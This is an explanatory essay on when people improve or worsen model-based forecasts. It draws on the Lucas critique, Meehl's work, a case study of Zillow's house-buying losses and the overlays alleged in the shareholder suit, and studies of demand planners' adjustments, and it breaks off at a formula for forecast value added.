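# Human involvement in data-driven forecasts and decisions: which missed context do people catch?

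## What a model trained on history leaves out, and where people can step in

Companies, banks and governments make many of their forecasts with data-driven models, which turn patterns in past records into predictions or decisions. A retailer uses one to predict next week's sales, a bank to predict which borrowers will default, and a foreign ministry to predict where fighting will break out. These models rely on the future resembling the past. It usually does, and then they are hard to beat. But a war, a tariff announcement or a shift in investor mood can change conditions before the data reflect it, and people who follow the news may know about the change while the model's output stays the same.

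Such knowledge is context, meaning information that bears on the outcome but is not among the model's inputs. Many organisations let people change or block the model's output so that they can use this context. The results are mixed. Zillow, an American property company, set offers for houses using a price model and staff who changed its figures, and lost heavily on those houses.

### From past records to a projection

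Suppose a retail chain wants to forecast weekly demand for one product. An analyst builds a table in which each row is a past week. Some columns hold the inputs, x, such as price, season and the previous week's sales, and one column holds the outcome, y, the number of units sold. The analyst chooses a form for the model, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, and a computer searches for the weights that minimize the average squared difference between predicted and actual sales. The analyst then runs a backtest, which tries the model on past weeks held back from the fitting. If the errors are acceptable, the chain enters this week's inputs to get the base forecast, which is the model's prediction for the coming week before anyone adjusts it.

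*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reduces forecasting from past data to counting. The model groups all past cases with the same inputs, counts how often each outcome followed, and uses that rate for the next case with those inputs. If we score forecasts by their average error, and the future is like the past, it is almost impossible to do better with the same inputs. For any case, the model can offer only p(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, as estimated from past cases.

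Predicting from historical data assumes that new inputs fall within the range of past ones, that the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, and that nobody behaves differently because of the forecast or the policy it serves. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

### Three kinds of failure

Inputs can fall outside the range of the historical data. If a product has always cost between 8 and 12 dollars and a tariff pushes it to 20, the weighted sum extends its straight line, and a decision tree (a model that sorts cases into bins) repeats its forecast for the most expensive weeks on record. The record has no data near 20 dollars to support either forecast.

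Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, tested this on share prices. They fitted models to daily data on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2007 to 2023, then froze them and ran them on Apple shares in 2024. On a map of news and economic indicators, the 2024 days were well apart from the training days. In cross-validation (repeated backtests inside the 2007–2023 data), the model that used only market figures had an excellent Sharpe ratio, the return earned per unit of risk, of 1.99. On Apple the ratio fell by about 3.6, to well below zero, a drop that could not be seen in the cross-validation scores. The test is harsh because it changes the asset along with the year, and some of the drop may come from applying an index model to a single company.

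In a structural break, the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes permanently, while the inputs themselves still look ordinary. For example, when a rival shop opens across the road, price, season and last week's sales all stay within their usual ranges, but a given price now sells fewer units. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, list new laws, wars and new products among the events that can make earlier data irrelevant.

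The first sign of a break in the data is usually a run of errors in one direction, and forecasters have long had a routine for correcting them. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas describes how forecasters lower an equation's constant term by the average error when it has over-predicted for several periods in a row. Lucas credits this practice with making the Wharton model's actual forecasts better than those from its published equations. But forecasters can make this correction only after the errors appear, whereas someone who saw a rival shop being built could adjust a sales forecast before the first error.

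Lucas brought up the habit on the way to a more damaging argument, which economists now call the Lucas critique. It concerns people who change their behaviour in response to a policy. Lucas wrote the model builders' picture of the economy as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where y is the state of the economy, x covers policy and other outside forces, ε stands for random shocks, and θ is the set of numbers that modellers estimate from the record. To compare two policies, they put in two different paths for x and hold θ fixed. But θ sums up the decisions of households and firms, who made those decisions in the light of the policies they expected. Under a new policy rule they decide differently, and θ moves.

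One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest. Earlier estimates of its effect had treated each credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year has an extra reason to invest now. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent credit that never lasts raises the amount of capital firms want by about seven times as much as a permanent credit would. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5.

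Another example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose sellers produce more when their own price rises because they can't immediately tell whether demand for their goods has risen or all prices have. Data from years of steady average inflation will then show that output reliably rises with inflation. But a government that permanently raises average inflation to increase output will gain nothing, because sellers will come to expect the higher rate and only unexpected inflation changes output.

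Lucas thought his critique mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting but was fundamental for judging policies. A model can predict the next quarter well and still be worthless for predicting the effects of a new rule, so a good backtest doesn't show that it can judge policies. Short-term forecasts can fail too, for example when a temporary income-tax surcharge changes spending habits at once. Lucas argued that if a policy follows a rule people understand, forecasters can hope to estimate how the model's parameters, θ, change with the rule, but they can't do this for unannounced, improvised policy changes.

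Machine-learning researchers study a closely related effect, performative prediction, in which people respond to the model's own forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the examples of drivers who congest a route because it was recommended as fast, and loan applicants who rearrange their finances to suit a credit-scoring model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which developers retrain the model on data that includes the altered behaviour. Sometimes the purpose of a forecast is to change the outcome. When a doctor acts on a predicted illness and prevents it, the next training set contains a patient who stayed well.

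### Why the stated uncertainty stays narrow

Many models come with a stated uncertainty, such as a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. An unusual event can widen this range only if it changes the model's inputs. Analysts compute the range from p(y | x), the distribution of outcomes y given inputs x, so two weeks with identical inputs get identical ranges. In the simplest case, they use the spread of past errors. Suppose the base forecast is 100 units with a range of 80 to 120, and on Monday the warehouse staff announce a strike that will cut sales by 30 units. No column records strikes, so the range stays at 80 to 120, while everyone who has heard the announcement expects sales of about 70.

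A price of 20 dollars is different because price is an input, and the standard formula for a fitted line widens the range as inputs move away from their historical average. But the extra width accounts only for uncertainty about the line's slope, not about whether the line still holds.

A model's forecast range can miss strikes even when its historical data includes them. If strikes hit one week in twenty, a 95% range can miss every strike week and still achieve exactly 95% coverage in a backtest, because it is right in the other nineteen weeks.

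### Meehl's broken leg

The standard example of this gap comes from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' forecasts with those of formulas. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg rightly lowers the figure to nearly zero. The table can't make this adjustment because, as Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock explain in *Judgmental Forecasting*, such influences are so infrequent that a model has to treat them as noise. In demand forecasting, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), the equivalent of a broken leg might be a supply shortage, a recent change of trend or a planned promotion.

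Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice something a formula lacks, but he insisted that someone track how such hunches turn out. He warned that people find reasons to treat the case in front of them as an exception far more often than exceptions occur.

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. Formulas were clearly more accurate than human judges in 64 studies, about as accurate in 64, and less accurate in 8, even though the judges in most of the studies had all the formula's data and more.

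People still seem to do worse than a formula when they see its answer first. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduce the book's account of fourteen counsellors who forecast the first-year marks of 543 college students after interviews of up to an hour. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, but the difference was of borderline significance. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an experiment in which people picked past winners of a baseball award after learning a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. Participants who knew baseball well did worse than those who did not, apparently because they set the rule aside more often, and both groups scored lower than they would have by always following it. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers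 had tested this kind of help in only a few settings.

The numbers in these studies are probably weaker evidence about a war or a tariff than they appear. The students, patients and parolees mostly resembled the people in the record, and Recht argues that a formula wins almost by definition under that condition. Where people did better, they often had information that the formula lacked. Dawes and colleagues mention an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients in person and beat a scoring system, though a later version of the system predicted survival better than such judgment did. A broken leg, or fact the formula misses, could become a new input if it keeps recurring, so people have a more durable advantage with events too rare or too new to fit.

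### Where people can act

Armstrong and Collopy list what experts may know that is missing from a series of past figures: recent events whose effects have not shown yet, past events that will not happen again, and expected events that have no precedent.

Knowing that a past event will not recur is most useful when training a model. The analyst chooses which columns to include, and can label or drop exceptional weeks so that the model does not treat a month of empty shelves as a collapse in demand. But dropping data can also remove useful evidence. Lucas remarked that American forecasters fitted their models to data from 1947 onwards and rarely used the annual figures for 1929–1946 even as a check, even though, according to their own theory, extreme years should have been especially informative. Leaving out the Depression and the war presumably made the fit tidier, but it left the models with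 no evidence on depressions or wars.

Adding more kinds of data does not always help either. In Khanna and colleagues' test, a version that added news and economic indicators to the market data also lost money on Apple stock in 2024. The only version that made money looked up earlier days with similar news and economic conditions and used them as a guide.

Testing is the natural stage for people to consider events without precedent. They have to supply these events themselves, because a backtest includes only what is in the historical record. In a stress test, they write a scenario and calculate the losses that would follow. In a reverse stress test, they start with a ruinous loss and ask which events could cause it. The Lucas critique applies here too, because the model still uses relationships from past data to turn the scenario into losses. If the scenario would change how customers behave,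 someone has to change those relationships as well.

People can account for recent news only at deployment, when the model is already in use. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve an output, or can change it, before it takes effect. An adjustment changes one forecast, an override replaces the model's decision with another, and an overlay shifts the outputs for a group of cases at once, such as all loans to restaurants. People can also monitor the model's inputs and errors, and halt it until they understand what has changed. Software can flag a price that leaves its historical range, but it cannot flag a strike that isn't recorded in the data.

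People's own faults also affect the forecast most directly during deployment. They may accept outputs without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias, or make unhelpful changes. Onkal-Atay and colleagues report that when special events interrupt an otherwise regular series, people tend to modify the model's forecasts where these are reliable and ignore them where they would have been a good starting point. However, in one experiment reviewed in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, business students who received rumours about where a series was heading made good use of the correct ones and soon spotted the false ones.

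### When an adjustment helps

Some short algebra shows what a planner has to get right. Let the base forecast be f and the outcome y = f + g + e, where g is the shift that context causes (zero in an ordinary week) and e is the remaining noise. The planner adds h to the forecast, so the error goes from g + e to g − h + e. Writing E for the average over many weeks, the change in mean squared error is

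$$E[(g-h+e)^2] - E[(g+e)^2] = E[h^2] - 2E[gh] - 2E[he].$$

If the adjustments are unrelated to the noise, the last term is zero, and adjusting reduces the error only when

$$2E[gh] > E[h^2].$$

The left side grows when the planner's adjustments follow real shifts. The right side is a penalty for every adjustment, well founded or not. In a single week with a real shift, the condition is lenient because the adjustment only has to go in the right direction and be less than twice the size of the shift. In a week with no shift, any adjustment adds h² to the squared error on average and has no benefit.

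Suppose a strike cuts demand by 30 units in one week out of twenty. The planner hears about it and lowers the forecast by 20. Ignoring noise, this reduces the squared error for that week from 900 to 100. Nothing unusual happens in the other nineteen weeks, but the planner adjusts the forecast anyway.

| Groundless adjustment in each ordinary week | Squared error added over 19 weeks | Squared error saved in the strike week | Net effect |
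|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 19 × 25 = 475 | 800 | Error falls by 325 |
| 7 units | 19 × 49 = 931 | 800 | Error rises by 131 |

The break-even point is just under 6.5 units. A planner who tinkers by 7 units does worse than the untouched model, even after catching the strike, adjusting in the right direction and covering two-thirds of the drop. Both basic faults, adjusting in the wrong direction and adjusting when there is no need, also appear in *JudgeCast* (2026), where a language model makes the adjustments.

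These verdicts depend on squared error, which counts a miss of 30 nine times as heavily as a miss of 10. On plain absolute error, and with no other noise, even the planner who tinkers by 5 loses, with 20 units saved against 95 added. (Noise would soften this, since some groundless adjustments then land closer to the outcome by luck.)

A manager who cannot tell the planner's good adjustments from the bad ones can still shrink them all. Multiplying each of the 7-unit planner's adjustments by 0.45 brings the total squared error to about 270 below that of the base forecast. Having fewer groundless adjustments in the first place would be better, and some evidence, mostly from laboratories, suggests how to achieve this. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, reports that requiring people to document their reasons can reduce such adjustments.

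The net result also depends on how often real shifts occur, which the planner does not control. With two strikes in twenty weeks instead of one, the 7-unit planner saves 1,600 and wastes 882, and beats the model. Habits that hurt in a calm year can help in a turbulent one, so a planner's record from calm years is a poor guide to whether to listen to that planner when a war starts.

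## Zillow Offers: a house-price model and the people who changed its offers

Since its founding in 2006, Zillow has published Zestimates, computer estimates of what individual houses are worth. For years a wrong Zestimate cost the company little, because it made its money by selling leads to estate agents. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. The industry calls such companies iBuyers. If an estimate was too high, Zillow could now pay too much for a house.

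### How Zillow priced a house

In the early days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, Zillow hired local agents to come up with their own price, which it compared with the algorithm's, and a team of property experts at its Seattle headquarters vetted the offers. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised a complaint by shareholders, who said that a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate and that further models then estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time.

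Each offer therefore depended on the house's current value and on how the market would move over the next few months. Local agents have plenty of context about current value. They can see damp in the cellar, or know that the house next door sold cheaply because of a divorce. Their advantage in predicting the market is much less obvious.

Bloomberg reported that by 2021 the median Zestimate error was 2% for houses already listed for sale and 6.9% for the rest. The gap probably exists because a listing includes an asking price chosen by the seller and an agent. The larger figure is the relevant one for Zillow Offers, because owners who want an instant offer have mostly not listed their houses yet. According to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021), Zillow hoped in November 2021 to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, which is an average of $400,000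 each. At that price, a 6.9% error is $27,600, and half of the errors on unlisted houses are larger than 6.9%.

Rich Barton, a co-founder, returned as chief executive in February 2019 and set a target of buying and selling 5,000 houses a month. Executives thought iBuying would make money only on a large scale. Bloomberg reported that under Barton, Zillow cut back both human checks to send offers faster, which also saved money. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate to make its initial offer in some markets. According to the complaint, pricing experts no longer took part in that step.

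### Prices outrun the model, then slow down

House prices rose very fast in early 2021, and Zillow's forecasting models underestimated the rise, so its offers were low and it bought fewer houses than it wanted. The houses it did buy were more profitable than planned. Zillow aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each house before interest, but in the second quarter it made 5.76%.

In June, Zillow announced an upgrade that let the Zestimate react faster to market trends. A person familiar with the decision told Bloomberg that the company also raised its offers during the second quarter. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 houses, more than twice as many as in the second, and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

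By then the market was cooling. Redfin (2021), a rival broker and iBuyer, told investors that annual price growth had peaked at 24% in May and fallen every month since, to 13% in September. These figures imply that a forecast made in May that repeated the previous year's growth from May to September would have overestimated September prices by almost 10%. Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, said in November that prices were still rising, but Zillow had bought houses at prices that assumed faster growth.

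Zillow also could not repair the houses fast enough. It hired 2,500 people in nine months, yet the median time it held a house rose from about 50 days for those sold in March to 84 days for those sold in October. In mid-October it stopped making new offers for the rest of the year and blamed shortages of labour and supplies. Analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets then found that two-thirds of the Zillow listings they examined had asking prices below what Zillow had paid, with an average discount of 4.5%.

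On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on houses it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Together these losses could reach $569 million, or about $30,000 a house.

### Unpredictable prices or deliberate overpayment

On Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), Barton blamed forecasting. Before launching, Zillow had used historical data and many simulations to test whether it could predict prices three to six months ahead. A pandemic, a frozen market and a record rise in prices followed, and the forecasts missed in both directions by more than Zillow had modelled as possible. Barton expected the 5.76% profit per house to become a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth quarter. He said it would be naive to treat these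 shocks as one-offs. He thought the business needed to be ten or twenty times larger, and said that at that size such errors could endanger the whole company.

The shareholders who sued in November 2021 blamed managers. They allege that Zillow fell behind its purchase targets and started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up, mainly by using overlays, which raised offers by a percentage. They say the overlays pushed offers well above what both the algorithm and Zillow's own pricing analysts indicated, so Zillow overpaid for thousands of houses. They also say that Zillow cut the scope of repairs and contractors' rates to save money. Some contractors then refused jobs, and unrepaired houses piled up.

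Two court orders give different sizes for the overlays. In December 2022, the District Court put the alleged average increase at 4% to 8% across all markets between about June and August 2021. In an August 2024 order, reproduced with the Ninth Circuit's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the same judge wrote that purchasing managers had raised offers by as much as 7%. Both orders cite the same paragraphs of the complaint, but the average can't have been 8% if the maximum was 7%. Neither figure is a finding of fact, because the judge had to assume the allegations were true in the first order and decided only whether the shareholders could sue as a group in the second.

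Zillow accepted that it had not relied on its algorithms alone, but argued that adding an overlay was no different from adjusting the pricing model. The argument has some merit. If a model's prices are 5% below the market, adding 5% to its output gives the same offer that day as correcting its growth rate. The offers can differ a month later, because a model that learns from new sales will lower its growth estimate when the market slows, whereas a fixed overlay stays until someone removes it.

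The complaint also says that purchases rose from an average of 1,823 houses a quarter before the overlays to 7,359 afterward. Zillow replied that no facts showed that high offers created demand, and that it was meeting existing demand in a competitive market.

The two explanations overlap, and Parker gave elements of both on the call. He said that after a good first quarter, Zillow decided to buy faster while prices were rising faster than it had forecast, and that price growth then slowed sharply.

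The expected result per house swung by 11 to 13 percentage points from the second quarter to the fourth. If the overlays averaged 4% to 8% and went fully into the prices paid, they account for roughly a third to three-quarters of that swing. Slower price growth, longer holding times and hurried sales would have to explain the rest. On these figures, if the allegation is true, Barton's explanation leaves out a large part of the loss.

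No court is likely to settle the question. The Ninth Circuit upheld the class in September 2025 and declined to rehear the case in January 2026. On 5 October, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal Zillow had filed in June (*Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger*, 2026). By then a judge had scheduled the trial for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2021). But on 28 October Zillow agreed to settle for $212.5 million (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The company admitted no wrongdoing, and a judge must still approve the settlement. Zillow (2026) expects to pay $165 million after insurance payments. The suit was about whether Zillow had misled investors, so even a trial might not have established how much the overlays cost.

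### How an unbiased model overpays

Zillow also faced what economists call adverse selection, which would have been a problem even without any overlay or slowdown. An iBuyer buys only the houses whose owners accept its offers, and owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high.

Suppose a model is right on average, but half its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. Owners know their houses and can ask an agent for a second opinion, so they accept high offers more often than low ones. In the table, they accept 16% of the high offers and 4% of the low ones. The overall rate is then 10%, about the share of serious sellers who took Zillow's offers.

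| Offer compared with true value | Offers made | Houses bought | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 too high | 500 | 80 | $1,600,000 |
| $20,000 too low | 500 | 20 | −$400,000 |
| All offers | 1,000 | 100 | $1,200,000 |

The buyer overpays by $12,000 a house on average, even though the model's errors cancel out across all 1,000 offers. More generally, let e be the offer minus the true value, and a(e) the probability that the owner accepts. The average overpayment on the houses bought is

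$$\frac{E[e\,a(e)]}{E[a(e)]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,\,a(e))}{E[a(e)]}$$

where the two sides are equal because the errors e average zero. The result is positive whenever owners are more likely to accept higher offers. An ordinary backtest misses this cost, because it measures the model's error on all houses that sold, including those whose owners would have turned the offer down.

If the buyer lowers every offer by $12,000, its offers are then either $8,000 too high or $32,000 too low. If owners refuse all the very low ones, it still overpays by $8,000 on every house it gets. An iBuyer can cover some of this with the fee it charges sellers, and it can use a local valuer to make its errors smaller. If a valuer's visit halved the errors to $10,000 and owners accepted at the same rates, the average overpayment would fall to $6,000. It would probably fall further, because owners would have less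 reason to prefer the high offers to the low ones. Saving $6,000 on a $400,000 house would pay for a good deal of a valuer's time, so Zillow may have lost more than it saved by cutting back its checks.

If the company then adds an overlay of 4%, or $16,000, to every offer, the high offers become $36,000 too high and the low ones only $4,000 too low. If owners now accept 30% of the high offers and 14% of the low ones, the company buys 220 houses instead of 100, and its average overpayment rises from $12,000 to about $23,300. Its total overpayment more than quadruples, from $1.2 million to $5.1 million.

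But if the model was $16,000 too low because prices had risen faster than its estimates, the same overlay only returns the company to the results in the first table. Zillow may have been in roughly this position in the spring. An overlay that fits the market in May can be far too large by August, so someone has to keep checking it against new sales.

### Redfin and Opendoor in the same market

Redfin faced the same market as Zillow but did the opposite, lowering its offers from March 2021 because it expected price growth to slow in the summer. By June it was pricing its offers on the assumption that houses would lose value before it could list them, and it kept lowering its offers until early September. Its third-quarter sales averaged 101.1% of the forecast price, and those it had booked so far in the fourth quarter averaged 100.0%. Redfin also had trouble with repairs. Its average preparation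 time rose from 28 to 37 days, so it limited purchases where it lacked capacity.

Redfin predicted the slowdown months ahead and acted on it, which weakens Barton's claim that prices were unpredictable. But this was a single forecast, and Redfin had less to lose by being cautious, because an owner who turned down a low cash offer could still list the house with Redfin's agents and earn it a commission. Redfin's chief executive, Glenn Kelman, told analysts that an iBuyer can grow to any size if it is willing to overpay. Redfin's home-buying segment was also much smaller, with revenue of $238 million in the quarter against Zillow's $1.2 billion, and it only broke even before overheads.

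Opendoor, the leading iBuyer, is harder to call cautious. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 15,181 houses, 79% more than in the second, and sold just under 6,000, according to RISMedia's *Leading iBuyer Opendoor Shrugs Off Zillow Crash* (2021). That is more than Zillow bought. Purchase numbers alone don't show whether Opendoor paid too much. Its finance chief, Carrie Wheeler, said it had made pricing and forecasting a priority from the start.

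Mortgage rates rose steeply in 2022, buyers withdrew, and Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion that year. Redfin closed its own home-buying business in late 2022. Shareholders sued Opendoor over its claims about its pricing algorithm, and the case settled for $39 million in January 2026. Opendoor had avoided a collapse like Zillow's in the 2021 slowdown, but that was poor evidence of how its pricing would cope with a sharper slowdown.

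### What a local valuer could have caught

Local valuers were well placed to catch errors on individual houses. They could see faults that the model had no column for, and they could compare an offer with recent sales on the same street. Such a comparison might have caught many of the overpayments of summer 2021. If prices were still rising when Zillow listed houses below cost, it had probably paid more for many of them than they were worth on the day it bought them. (Part of the discount reflects Zillow's hurry to sell, so this evidence isn't conclusive.)

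Valuers could not have predicted how far national price growth would fall by the autumn, but they might have noticed the slowdown early. Redfin's figures suggest that agents were seeing less competition among buyers. The share of its customers' offers that faced rival bids fell from 74% in April to 59% in September. In Boise, Salt Lake City and Tacoma, sellers had cut the price of more than 40% of listings by the autumn, compared with under 12% earlier in the year. Agents notice a lack of rival bids when they make an offer, but the price enters the sales data only after the purchase closes. Valuers would also have heard from contractors who were turning down Zillow's work.

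The growth target was a problem that no valuation could have fixed. Managers could see at once when the model's offers were too low, because Zillow missed its purchase target, but when offers were too high, Zillow seemed to be on track until the loss appeared at resale, months later. Managers therefore had much more reason to correct low offers than high ones, much like demand planners, whose adjustments also lean upward. Zillow's managers also chose to buy three times as many houses as they sold in the third quarter, and to pay contractors less while needing more of them.

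The managers had some real context, since they knew in the spring that prices were rising faster than the model predicted. Their mistake, if the complaint is accurate, was to apply that knowledge to every market and to keep applying it after growth had slowed. Bringing back the local agents would have helped only if managers had been unable to override the agents' prices. By the shareholders' account, Zillow still had pricing analysts in the summer of 2021, and managers raised offers well above the analysts' figures too.

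## Demand planners who adjust computer forecasts

Zillow is a single case, and the court papers leave much of it in dispute. Demand planning offers far more evidence on what people add to a model. Manufacturers and retailers forecast sales of thousands of products, and their staff change many of these forecasts. Within weeks, the sales figures show whether each change helped.

At the start of each week or month, software calculates a base forecast for every product from its past sales. A common method is exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent sales more weight. Planners then meet colleagues from sales, marketing and production, and change the forecasts they think are wrong. Someone may have heard that a supermarket is about to discount the product, that a strike will close a depot, or that a rival is launching a competing brand. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016), in *Do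 ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, also list reasons unrelated to missing context. Planners change forecasts to match senior managers' targets, to feel that the forecasts are their own, or because they see a pattern in random movements.

### Results at four companies

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and compared the computer forecasts and the planners' adjusted versions with actual sales. On average, planners improved accuracy at three of the companies. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), analyzes 66,068 forecasts, mostly from 2004 and 2005, for 1,536 products.

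Planners changed 92% of the monthly forecasts at a food company, 63% at a drug company and 61% at a maker of cleaning products. At a national retailer that forecast weekly, they changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The retailer's four forecasters had little time to change more because they had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, whereas the drug company spent about 80 hours of staff time a month on 17 review meetings (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*).

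The table shows how far forecasts missed, as a percentage of actual sales, before and after planners changed them.

| Forecasts | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised (4,013) | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered (3,392) | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised (3,049) | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
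| Retailer, lowered (2,409) | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy on every measure. When manufacturers raised one, the median error fell but the average error rose, so a minority of very bad increases must have outweighed many modest improvements. Measuring error as a percentage of actual sales somewhat exaggerates the harm from bad increases, because a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount.

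Across raised and lowered forecasts together, the manufacturers' planners cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned increases, but that figure seems to cover only the lowered forecasts. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts the planners changed, the gain would have been about 9 points, still more than double the actual gain.

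At the manufacturers, larger adjustments also went in the right direction more often than smaller ones. The larger half of increases did so 74% of the time and the smaller half only 55%, little better than chance. For cuts, the figures were 79% and 63%. At the retailer, small increases went in the right direction just 36% of the time.

Some of the planners' success came from correcting the forecasts of weak software. None of the four companies had tuned its software properly, and at the retailer, the base forecast was less accurate than a naive forecast that repeated the last period's sales. But when the manufacturers' planners lowered forecasts, they did more than correct for weak software. Their average error of 26.6% was also far below the naive forecast's 41.4%.

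### Why small changes and increases go wrong

People readily find a reason for every movement in a sales graph, even the random ones. In review meetings that Fildes and Goodwin observed, managers studied the latest movements closely and often ignored older data. Forecasters at one company never fitted the software to more than three years of sales because they believed earlier trends had been different, though there was no sign that they had tested this. Sometimes they used only six months, which is too little data for the software to separate a trend from noise. The resulting poor base forecast gives planners more to correct.

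Planners seemed to make many small changes mainly to show that they had looked at the forecast. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings change more of the early forecasts and, once they are tired, approve the later ones unchanged. Planners need more nerve to make a large change, because senior managers will ask about it if it turns out to be wrong. They therefore tend to make one only when they have reliable news of an event, such as a big customer cancelling an order.

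Planners often increase a forecast because of a promotion, and the sales and marketing staff who tell them about it tend to be enthusiastic. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases were in the wrong direction, because sales came in below the base forecast. Of the increases that followed a wrong-way change, 43% were also in the wrong direction. If planners had expected the right event in the wrong month, their next increase should usually have been right.

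Forecasters are not always optimistic. In the experiments in *Use and misuse of information* (2016), participants knew the average boost that past promotions had given to sales, but other details about the products distracted them and they forecast too small a boost. In a 1994 American survey, 70% of forecasters preferred to forecast too low. The tendency to forecast too high at these companies may therefore come as much from colleagues, targets and fear of empty shelves as from any general human trait.

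The retailer's results were terrible because its forecasters often raised a forecast of, say, 500 units to 550 to have enough stock for an unusually busy week. This is a sensible way to choose a stock level, but it doesn't estimate likely sales. If another department then adds its own safety stock, the company pays twice to cover the same risk.

Clear instructions may not stop forecasters from letting stock targets influence their demand forecasts. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which this happened even though the researchers had told forecasters to predict the most likely demand and rewarded them for accuracy. In the paper's own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, a high target led to more over-forecasting during promotions.

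### Larger data sets, and what planners do after a big mistake

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to reduce accuracy, and large cuts worked best. The results varied widely between data sets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the analysis, give a range of 16.5% to 84.4%, which appears to be the share of products whose forecasts became more accurate.

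There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) say that planners seemed to react to irrelevant things instead, and that one common trigger was a large error in the previous forecast. Averages like these are therefore a poor measure of how much real context helps, because they mix the few adjustments based on it with many that are not.

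Petropoulos and colleagues looked at what happens after an adjustment has gone badly wrong. They scored each adjustment by comparing it with the change that would have been perfect:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{planner's forecast} - \text{base forecast}}{\text{actual sales} - \text{base forecast}}$$

A β of 1 means the planner's forecast was exactly right, a β between 0 and 2 means the adjustment improved the forecast, and a negative β means the planner adjusted in the wrong direction. The researchers called an adjustment a big loss when β was below −1 or above 3, because the planner's error is then more than twice the software's. If the base forecast is 100 and sales are 110, a planner who forecast 135 has a β of 3.5, because the forecast needed to rise by 10 and the planner raised it by 35.

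The data covered 774 products of a multinational drug company from October 2004 to October 2006, with more than 18,000 adjustments. Only 49% of the adjustments improved accuracy, and 25% caused big losses in accuracy. After a big loss, managers were more likely than usual to make another very large change, and they tended to adjust the forecast in the same direction. These follow-up forecasts were 14% less accurate than the software's. In other months, the managers' forecasts were 1.7% more accurate than the software's.

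After two big losses in a row, the software's errors were smaller than normal. If managers had been repeating a mistake for a good reason, such as a delayed product launch now expected next month, the software would have made a large error when the launch happened. Petropoulos and colleagues concluded that managers were acting boldly on poor information and kept trusting that information after it had failed.

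This also limits how well a company can judge an adjustment by its size, since a large change is a good sign only where planners need a good reason to make one. At the drug company, small changes left accuracy about the same, while very large ones made it 7% worse.

Knowing that a forecast comes from AI may affect how much planners adjust it. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. After poor performance, managers made larger adjustments when they knew the forecast came from an AI system than when it came from a traditional model.

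### Forecast value added and the tracking signal

A company can find out whether its own planners help by calculating forecast value added. As *Phorecaster365* (2026) defines it, this is the error of the earlier forecast minus the error after the adjustment, for the same products and dates. With f for the base forecast, h for the planner's change and y for actual sales, and counting the error in units,

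$$\text{FVA} = |y - f| - |y - (f + h)|.$$

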